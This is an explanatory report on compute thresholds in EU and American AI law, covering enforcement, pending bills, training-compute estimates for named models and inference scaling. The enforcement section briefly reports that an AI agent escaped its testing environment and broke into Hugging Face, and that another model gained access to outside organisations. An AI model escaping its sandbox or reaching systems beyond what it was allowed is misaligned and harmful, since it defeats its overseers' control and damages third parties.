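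The forecast assumes that developers will keep dividing computation much as they have. If they put a larger share into a few giant runs, or into inference, fewer models would cross the threshold. This uncertainty probably justifies the wide intervals, but even 103 models would be more than three times the count of June 2025. A regulator that expected to study a handful of models closely would have to hire many more people or examine each model less carefully.

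A relative threshold would keep the number of new models covered each year steadier. Kumar and Manning also considered a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much computation as the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

A threshold that depends on other developers' training runs is harder to obey than a fixed one. A developer can compare its plans with 10^25, but it doesn't know how much computation a rival is using in secret, and outsiders' estimates can be wrong by a factor of several. A single enormous run would raise the threshold for everyone. A model regulated last year could then fall below the threshold this year without becoming any safer, because another developer had built a larger one.

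European law combines the two approaches. The threshold is fixed, but exceeding it creates only a presumption that a model is among the most advanced, and the Commission says that this standard will rise over time. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. A provider whose model used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has a better chance of avoiding the duties as the frontier advances. But the provider must first notify the Commission and make its case, and the Commission must read the evidence, so an outdated threshold creates work for both even when the provider wins.

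Whether the threshold should rise depends on its purpose. If it is meant to identify the most advanced models, it should rise with them. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 4.4 times a year, a threshold that had kept pace since December 2023 would be about 8.5 × 10^26 by December 2026. If it is meant to catch models with a certain dangerous ability, better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The Act's definition of systemic risk points to the first purpose, although a model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't lose that ability when better models appear.

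The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that it drafts itself and that the European Parliament or the Council of member states can block. Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, and the Commission has said that it could also add other thresholds. Neither the article nor the guidelines set a date or a formula for changing the threshold, so the easiest course for the Commission is to leave it alone. An annual review would give developers some warning of changes and oblige the Commission to defend its number.

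So far the Commission has not changed the threshold. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported that the technology lobby group CCIA, whose members include Apple, Amazon and Google, called the threshold outdated and wanted it raised. An internal Commission document from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months.

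The amendments to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 also left the threshold unchanged. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which incorporates them, still sets it at 10^25 operations. In May 2026, the Commission's page for the guidelines listed only the July 2025 text.

*EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the same internal document gave low priority to the criteria for designating models with systemic risk. Designation is the Act's remedy for a dangerous model that needed little computation. If the Commission changes neither the threshold nor the criteria, it will receive more notifications about ordinary models without a clearer way to designate unusual ones.

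### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These models include GPT-4 and the first Gemini, around which the threshold was set.

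Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the AI Office's first formal requests for information to 24 August and says that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One concerned security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

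Some of the questions followed incidents in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relies on reporting by Euronews, says that the AI Office found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents. It may not cover the OpenAI incident, because its duties depend on a provider placing a model on the EU market and the agent was still being tested.

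In September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). No fine, recall or restriction under these rules had been reported by mid-October. That partly reflects the AI Office's stated approach, which is to hold technical talks with companies first and use formal powers where talks fall short (CADE, *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*). Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI said that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). By October the Commission faced complaints about the pace and resourcing of its work (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

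The reported subjects of the requests do not include any provider's operation count. The AI Office could ask for one, because the technical documentation that providers must keep covers the computational resources they used. It could then compare the total with the developer's logs and stated assumptions, and with any chip counts and running hours a cloud company could confirm. If the developer owned the chips, almost all of that evidence would come from the developer.

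## The American threshold of 10^26 operations

American lawmakers use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European one. It first appeared in an executive order that lasted less than 15 months. Lawmakers have kept copying it since, often word for word. It is now law in California, and the main AI safety bill in Congress would apply it nationwide.

### The executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government if they were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a broadly trained model that could seriously threaten security or public health. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the order defined this term twice. One definition described a model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed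 well at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. That left a lot to judgment, so a simpler definition decided who had to report until the Commerce Department wrote its own. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. (Integer operations work on whole numbers. Because the order counted them too, a developer couldn't avoid the threshold by changing how its chips stored numbers.)

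The American threshold was meant for models that came after GPT-4, which had used about a fifth of 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. The European threshold was low enough to cover GPT-4.

The order also required reports on computing clusters with a theoretical top speed above 10^20 operations per second, if the machines shared a data centre and a fast network. About 100,000 H100s would reach that speed, and at 40% utilisation they would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, so the two thresholds were well matched. If the owner of a large cluster reported no large model, the government would at least have known to ask what the cluster was being used for.

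In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made companies report every quarter on training runs and clusters above these thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. The department never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

A week earlier, the outgoing administration had applied the 10^26 threshold to exports. Its export framework, which mainly limited chip sales, also required a licence to send abroad the parameters of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published them. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework.

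### California's definition

California's legislature had already tried to use the figure in SB 1047, a bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. *Legal Considerations* compares two versions of the bill. The May 2024 version covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or if it could be expected to perform as well as a model trained with that much computation in 2024. The performance test was meant to catch models that reached the same ability with less computation. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the legislature replaced this test with a cost requirement. The final version covered a model trained from scratch only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computation cost more than $100 million.

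When the paper appeared, any model over 10^26 operations would also have cost more than $100 million, so the extra cost test excluded no models at first, though it probably would have later. At 40% utilisation and $2 an hour for an H100, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. Training at 8 bits could cut this to about $70 million, which would have put the model outside the law.

SB 53, the successor, has been in effect since January 2026 and has no cost test. Counsel Stack, a legal database, reproduces its definitions. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other "material modifications". A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model and has used or intends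 to use that much computation. A "large frontier developer" is one whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Tam's *United States*, a guide for AI developers and their business partners.

A model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train is at three times the European Union's threshold, so EU law presumes that it has systemic risk. It isn't a frontier model under California's SB 53, because it is at only 30% of that law's threshold. The developer could add almost 7 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, more than twice the original run, before SB 53 applied. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 4.4 times a year, the largest training runs reach California's threshold about 19 months after they reach Europe's.

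The definition is far shorter than the Commission's guidelines and leaves out most of the hard cases, including synthetic data, discarded runs and the training of a teacher model. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 4 × 10^26 FLOP and then uses 2 × 10^25 to train a student on its outputs. The teacher is a frontier model, but the student apparently isn't, although it may be nearly as capable. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered a student of a frontier model if the computation for the student cost more than $5 million. The computation for the student in this example would have cost about $28 million.

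The definition of a frontier developer may also leave a gap when two companies train one model. If the first uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP and the second adds 3 × 10^25, the finished model is over the threshold. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intended to use, more than 10^26 FLOP, and on the most natural reading neither company qualifies. The European rules have a similar gap.

New York has since amended the RAISE Act to follow California's main tests, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The amended act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam. Utah's HB 286 would have used the same two numbers, but it died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor plans to reintroduce it.

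### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The bill uses California's definition of a frontier model almost unchanged, then sorts developers by size. The figures below come from the bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and the description of the duties also draws on the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

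| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model at release; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; have an independent audit every year |
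| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a federally licensed verifier to assess its safeguards continuously |

Revenue and spending are totals for the previous 36 months and include affiliates, so a parent company can't move a lab into a lower tier by making it a separate firm. Developers recalculate both totals on the first day of each month. Under California's rule, by contrast, a company whose revenue jumps in February doesn't become "large" until the following January.

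AI development spending covers training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation. The bill counts money when a company pays it or becomes liable for it, even if the company's accounts spread the cost of a data centre over many years. If the same chips both train models and serve customers, the company still has to decide how much of the cost belongs to development.

The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the computation, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. Oddly, it requires the Under Secretary to take account of more efficient algorithms when setting the thresholds, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower the computation threshold, which only Congress could do. The bill also has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development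 or use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but this power would not cover an equally dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, because it would not count as a frontier model.

### The November redraft

The July bill would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office said the ban was aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November 2026, after Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, Trahan released a summary of a new version. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

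If stricter state laws remained in force, a state could presumably lower its own threshold to 10^25 operations and regulate models that the federal law did not cover. The July version would have prevented this.

The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him. By the end of November she had not released the full text. The published accounts don't mention a change to the 10^26 definition or the tiers, but only the text can confirm that both remain.

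The July bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package of AI bills could be ready for a floor vote in December. Neither version had become law by early December. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed lapses when its term ends in early January, so Trahan would have to introduce hers again. Her party will control the House, but the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain while a Republican president can veto it.

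### Regulating the company or the model

Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, defended the tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Audits and safety staff cost about the same whether a company earns $20 million or $20 billion, so a rule that a large company can easily afford could put a start-up out of business.

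Lawmakers could go further by dropping the operation count and regulating any company that spends enough on AI. Many important safeguards, such as secure buildings, staff who can stop a release and a procedure for handling accidents, protect every model a company makes. Spending is also harder to hide than computation, because auditors already check companies' accounts. Splitting a system into several models, distilling a large model into a small one or discarding 19 candidates out of 20 would not help a developer escape regulation, because it would still have paid for all that work.

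One obvious objection to a test based on size alone is that a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's income. The test would miss a small team that used a better algorithm or a strong open-weight model to build something dangerous on a modest budget. The tests in the FRONTIER Act are open to a related objection, because a developer must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier. A lab funded by investors could spend $12 billion and stay in the lowest tier because it sells almost nothing.

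Four invented developers show how the rules differ. Spending is the total over three years, and revenue is the same each year.

| Developer | Its largest model | EU | California | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion a year in revenue, $3 billion in AI spending | 3 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered | Not covered |
| $10 million a year, $600 million in spending | 1.5 × 10^26 | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
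| No revenue, $12 billion in spending | 1.5 × 10^26 | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| $300 million a year, $1.5 billion in spending | 1.5 × 10^26 | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier developer | Large |

The American texts combine the two approaches but keep some weaknesses of each. A developer must first exceed 10^26 operations, so the company tests can only reduce its duties, much as the cost test in SB 1047 could only remove models from the law. The tests do not extend those duties to the first developer in the table, which spends $1 billion a year on AI. Even a very large developer's safety framework has to cover only its frontier models, so it could leave out the student model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

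Joining the tests with "or" would fix much of this. A law could cover any company that spends $1 billion on AI development and anyone who trains a model above 10^26 operations, with lighter duties for the small developers in the second group. It would still miss a cheap, dangerous model from a small team. To cover such a model, a regulator needs some power to act based on what a model can do, as the Commission has.

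### The developer's own figure

SB 53's definitions don't specify a counting method or a margin of error, and they don't provide for anyone outside the company to check the total. For these definitions, *Legal Considerations* is too optimistic in arguing that training computation is easy to measure and verify, so that one can determine "with high certainty" whether a model exceeds a threshold. Suppose a developer's chips perform 1.2 × 10^26 operations, a quarter of them to recalculate intermediate results. That total is above California's threshold, but leaving out the recalculation reduces it to 9 × 10^25, which is below. The words "trained using" seem to support counting the recalculation, whereas the Frontier Model Forum's guidance supports leaving it out.

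The FRONTIER Act would bring in outside auditors and verifiers, but only after a developer had decided for itself that the law covered it. The annual audit tests whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. Licensed verifiers could demand a company's internal records at any time, presumably including training logs, but they would work only with very large developers, which could hardly pass for small ones. A company that said its biggest model took 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, would have no auditor, no verifier and no entry in the federal register. Fines of up to $1 million a day might discourage it from lying, but they would apply only if someone discovered the lie. Biden's order would have given the government a list of large clusters to compare with the reports on models, but neither California's law nor the July bill restores that list.

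## Training estimates for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5

Outsiders can check a model's total training computation only if the developer publishes enough about the model. Meta did so for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek did so for DeepSeek-V3 that December. Both models are now old and serve only as worked examples. Epoch AI's page *Llama 3.1-405B* ranks Llama 162nd of 240 models on a combined index of test scores, down from third of 67 when it came out. OpenAI has revealed much less about GPT-5, so outsiders must infer its total from indirect evidence.

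### Llama 3.1 405B, counted twice

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to the company's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The usual formula gives:

6 × 4.05 × 10^11 parameters × 1.56 × 10^13 tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. It is nearly four times the European threshold, but only 38% of the American one.

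The hardware method gives a somewhat higher number. Meta lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the model. With 16,384 chips at work on ordinary-length texts, each chip managed about 400 trillion FLOP/s, or 41% of its peak speed. There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so:

3.084 × 10^7 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 17% more than the first estimate. The formula leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others in the same text, which probably explains about half of the gap. In its benchmarking instructions for this model, Nvidia counts 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for a text of 8,192 tokens, 9% more than the formula gives. At that rate, the whole run took 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

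Lost time could explain the rest of the gap between the two estimates. Training stopped 466 times in one 54-day period, mostly because of confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Meta says useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. The estimates match if the chip-hours include the stoppages and useful training took up 93% of the time. Recalculating intermediate results inflates some hardware counts, but it probably isn't the cause here, since Meta had enough memory to avoid it on texts of ordinary length.

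The match supports the arithmetic, but all the inputs came from Meta. Suppose an inspector had confirmed the chip-hours independently. The reported total of 3.8 × 10^25 implies that the chips ran at about 35% of their peak, which is plausible. A false claim of 2.2 × 10^25 would also have looked plausible, because it implies 20%, the bottom of the range for honest runs. But to get below the European threshold, Meta would have had to claim that 16,000 expensive chips ran at 9% of their peak for months, so the check would probably have caught the only understatement that mattered legally.

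### DeepSeek-V3 and its idle parameters

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, far more than Llama, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Many of its layers contain a large number of small networks called experts. For each token, the model scores the experts and sends the token only to the highest-scoring ones, plus a few that handle every token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that 37 billion parameters are active for any one token and that pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens.

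| Parameters counted | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Active only | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| All | 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion | 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP |

The first total is a third of the European threshold, and the second is six times the threshold. The first is correct because an expert does no arithmetic for tokens it doesn't receive. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows the same convention for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, of which only 13 billion are active. It gives a total of 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for that model.

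DeepSeek's chip-hours support the lower figure. Pre-training took 2.664 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower links between chips. Spreading 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP over those hours gives about 340 trillion FLOP/s per chip. That is 35% of the chip's peak at 16 bits but only 17% of its peak at 8 bits, the precision DeepSeek used for much of the arithmetic. A regulator who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 40% of the 8-bit peak would estimate 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the real total. Assuming 60% would give 1.1 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model over the threshold.

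The same report gives a cost of $5.576 million for all of the official training, at $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek says this excludes its earlier research and experiments. Only 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours went to post-training, the rounds of training after pre-training. In those rounds, DeepSeek distilled reasoning skills into the model from one of its own R1-series models. The chip-hours don't include R1's own training, which wouldn't count towards the total under the European Commission's guidelines anyway.

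Llama 3.1 took more than 11 times as much computation as DeepSeek-V3, but DeepSeek-V3 is the better model. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek reports 59.1 for DeepSeek-V3 and Meta reports 50.7 for Llama 3.1. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, DeepSeek-V3 scores 88.5 and Llama 3.1 scores 87.3. Each company ran its own tests, so small differences mean little. Although it is the weaker model, Llama 3.1 is the only one of the two that European law presumes to have systemic risk.

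### How Epoch AI estimates closed models

Developers have never routinely published the inputs for these estimates. *Please Report Your Compute*, an opinion piece in a computing journal, found that none of the prize-winning papers from three leading AI conferences in 2021 stated its computation in clear terms such as FLOP. Companies that sell access to their models have an extra reason for secrecy, since competitors can learn something about their methods and costs from the total computation.

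Epoch AI therefore works with whatever information becomes public. For GPT-4, it used secondhand reports about the chips and the length of the training run. For Mistral Large, it divided the known cost of training by a cloud company's prices. After Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, Epoch AI concluded that training took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

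If even hints like these are missing, it works backwards from test scores:

1. It collects the scores of models whose training compute is known, leaving out those that used computation less efficiently than the Llama 3 family.
2. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates score to training compute.
3. It finds the point on each curve that matches the closed model's score and reads off the computation.
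4. It takes the median of the results across all the tests.

Epoch AI checked the method on models with known totals, leaving each model out of the curve when estimating its total. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the predecessor of V3, the method estimated 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the real total was 1.0 × 10^24. For Qwen-2.5 72B, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold, but the real total was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

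DeepSeek-V2 shows the method's main weakness. When a developer finds a more efficient way to train, its model scores higher than others trained with the same amount of computation, so the method overestimates how much was used. Epoch AI also doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores depend partly on computation used after training. Most leading models since late 2024, including GPT-5, have been reasoning models.

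### Why GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February.

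Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. Then they found ways to train models to reason, mainly with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques allow developers to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training, though the estimate is based on limited data and the saving varies from test to test. For example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

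OpenAI could in theory have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, post-training data and chips for the necessary experiments. OpenAI was also under pressure from Anthropic, whose models were better at coding. So it probably did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

These estimates cover only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 likely took more computation to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. OpenAI's projected spending on computation for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A rule that counted all development computation would probably rank GPT-5 above GPT-4.5, reversing their order by final training run.

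The argument is persuasive as a ranking, but it doesn't give a total. Even GPT-4.5's total is unclear, with estimates on both sides of California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's list of large models puts it at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and labels the estimate low-precision. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, says GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pre-training computation as GPT-4, which would mean about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes an OpenAI engineer who said the company was aiming for a tenfold jump and had to train across several clusters.

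Knowing that GPT-5 took less computation to train than GPT-4.5 therefore gives only a rough upper limit. If the best guess for GPT-5 were 5 × 10^25, the factor of 31 that Epoch AI allows for its most speculative entries would mean the true figure could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^27. GPT-5 almost certainly exceeds the European threshold, given OpenAI's resources and the model's abilities, but no outsider can say with confidence whether it exceeds the American one.

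Few or no public estimates exist for the leading models of 2026. Epoch AI's published list of models above 10^25 FLOP dates from about mid-2025 and doesn't include GPT-5. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more computation than GPT-4.5, because reinforcement learning would soon exhaust the gains it could make with little computation and OpenAI was adding a lot of chips. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but no public total is available to test the prediction. Outsiders can still calculate totals for open models whose developers publish parameter and token counts. The European Commission may have better figures than the public, since providers must send it an estimate when they notify it of a model.

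### Does more computation mean a more capable model?

In 2024, Heim and Koessler called compute thresholds the best tool then available for selecting models for closer study. They thought it was misguided to ask whether capability thresholds would be better, because regulators could use both.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued the same year against writing a fixed computation threshold into law. Ansari quotes her view that the relationship between computation and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", which makes such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her objection also applies to using a threshold as a filter, because a dangerous model below it would not get the closer look that Heim and Koessler had in mind.

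There is strong evidence that more pre-training still makes a model better, as long as the method stays the same. Before training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta trained a series of small models with at most 10^22 FLOP each. It used them, along with the older Llama 2 models, to predict the big model's score on a test of science questions. The prediction was only slightly too low, although the big model used almost 4,000 times as much computation as the largest of the small ones. tmychow fitted a similar trend to eight Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 scored at least as well as the trend implied.

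The link is much looser across different methods. GPT-4.5 was on trend, but Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Epoch AI notes that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's computation. Three times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, so most of those models were below California's threshold.

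Reinforcement learning has further weakened the link between training compute and ability. Epoch AI says that tripling post-training became at least as useful as tripling pre-training. When post-training was 1% of the total, tripling it added only 2% to the compute count, even though ability improved a lot. This can't continue for long. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to the same size in eight months, and further increases would then clearly raise the total. The count might then follow ability more closely again, provided the rules include post-training, as the European and Californian ones do. But outsiders would find the count harder to estimate, because they would need to know how many practice answers the model generated as well as how many tokens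 it was trained on.

Small models are the clearest problem for a threshold. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that abilities which first appear in the leading models are likely to be widely available within a year, in open models that run on a personal computer. A model with 30 billion parameters would need 56 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. None of the open models that *UberWeb* compares used more than 36 trillion. A developer can make such a model by distillation from a larger one, and the threshold will probably never apply to it. (Its user can then improve the answers by spending more computation on each one, which Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) sees as a threat to training thresholds in general.)

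### How long 10^25 keeps its meaning

How long a fixed computation threshold stays meaningful depends on how fast algorithms improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed more than 200 test results for models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the computation needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every 8 months, a nearly 3-fold improvement per year. The margin of error was 5 to 14 months, or from more than 5-fold to less than 2-fold per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 study led by Ho, put many tests on one scale and found higher rates that were broadly consistent with the earlier estimates.

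Nobody knows the current rate precisely, so the table uses both 3-fold and 6-fold. It starts with a model that needed exactly 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, when the European Union's negotiators agreed on the threshold, and shows how much computation an equally capable model would need later.

| Date | If efficiency improves 3-fold a year | If it improves 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
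| December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| December 2025 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| December 2026 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

The requirement falls to a tenth of the threshold after about 25 months at the slower rate, in January 2026, and after 15 months at the faster rate, in the spring of 2025. Either way, the threshold had lost most of its original meaning before the AI Office could enforce the duties in August 2026. By December 2026, the faster rate puts the requirement below 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. At $2 per H100-hour, a run that cost $14 million in 2023 would by then cost about $500,000 at the slower rate and $65,000 at the faster one.

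These are averages, and single comparisons can be misleading. DeepSeek-V3 appeared five months after Llama 3.1 and used less than a tenth of the computation, a much faster drop than even the 6-fold rate. But Meta had avoided the mixture-of-experts design to keep training stable, so part of the difference came from a design choice rather than five months of progress. Some techniques may also work well only in very large runs, in which case a small developer wouldn't get the full saving.

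Hooker's case against a fixed compute threshold looks stronger now than it did in 2024, and such a threshold can't show that the models below it are safe. Heim and Koessler's more modest claim partly holds, because the largest developers can use the same efficient methods with far more computation, and a model at 10^27 FLOP is still worth examining. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for regulating through computation but accepts that progress in hardware and software will weaken many such measures over time.

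Heim and Koessler suggest studying "effective compute", which multiplies the raw count by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. The right multiplier is hard to choose. DeepSeek-V3 came out a year after the European threshold was agreed. Its effective compute is 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP with a multiplier of 3, just below the threshold, and 2 × 10^25 with a multiplier of 6, well above it. A regulator could find the right multiplier by testing the model's capabilities, but it could then act on the test results and would hardly need the count.

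## Reasoning models and computation spent in use

A model's results can improve after training ends, because whoever runs it can let it work longer on a problem, or run many copies at once and keep the best answer. Inference for users doesn't count towards either the European or the American threshold, so the total computation used in training can understate what a model can do.

### Better answers from the same model

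OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. Before answering, o1 wrote a long series of intermediate steps, in which it could correct mistakes and switch to a different approach. Each step added tokens and therefore computation.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 12%. o1's score rose to 83% when it gave the most common answer from 64 attempts, and to 93% when a scoring program ranked 1,000 attempts. o1's training compute was the same in all three cases, so a regulator who knew only that total couldn't have predicted which score a user would get.

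*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives an older example from the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves before playing. The same network reached only 3,055 without the search, about the level of a professional player.

### How far extra computation helps

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular published in March 2026. AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at a hacking task. When a model filled its memory, a tool condensed its earlier work so that it could continue. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, and newer models gained more than older ones. About 8% of the tasks could be solved with 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. An attempt at the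 full budget cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

AISI then tested other kinds of work and found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software tasks by about 25%, according to *More compute, more capability*. It also estimated the longest hacking task that a model could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the leading models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, so an evaluator using the smaller budget would have badly underestimated them.

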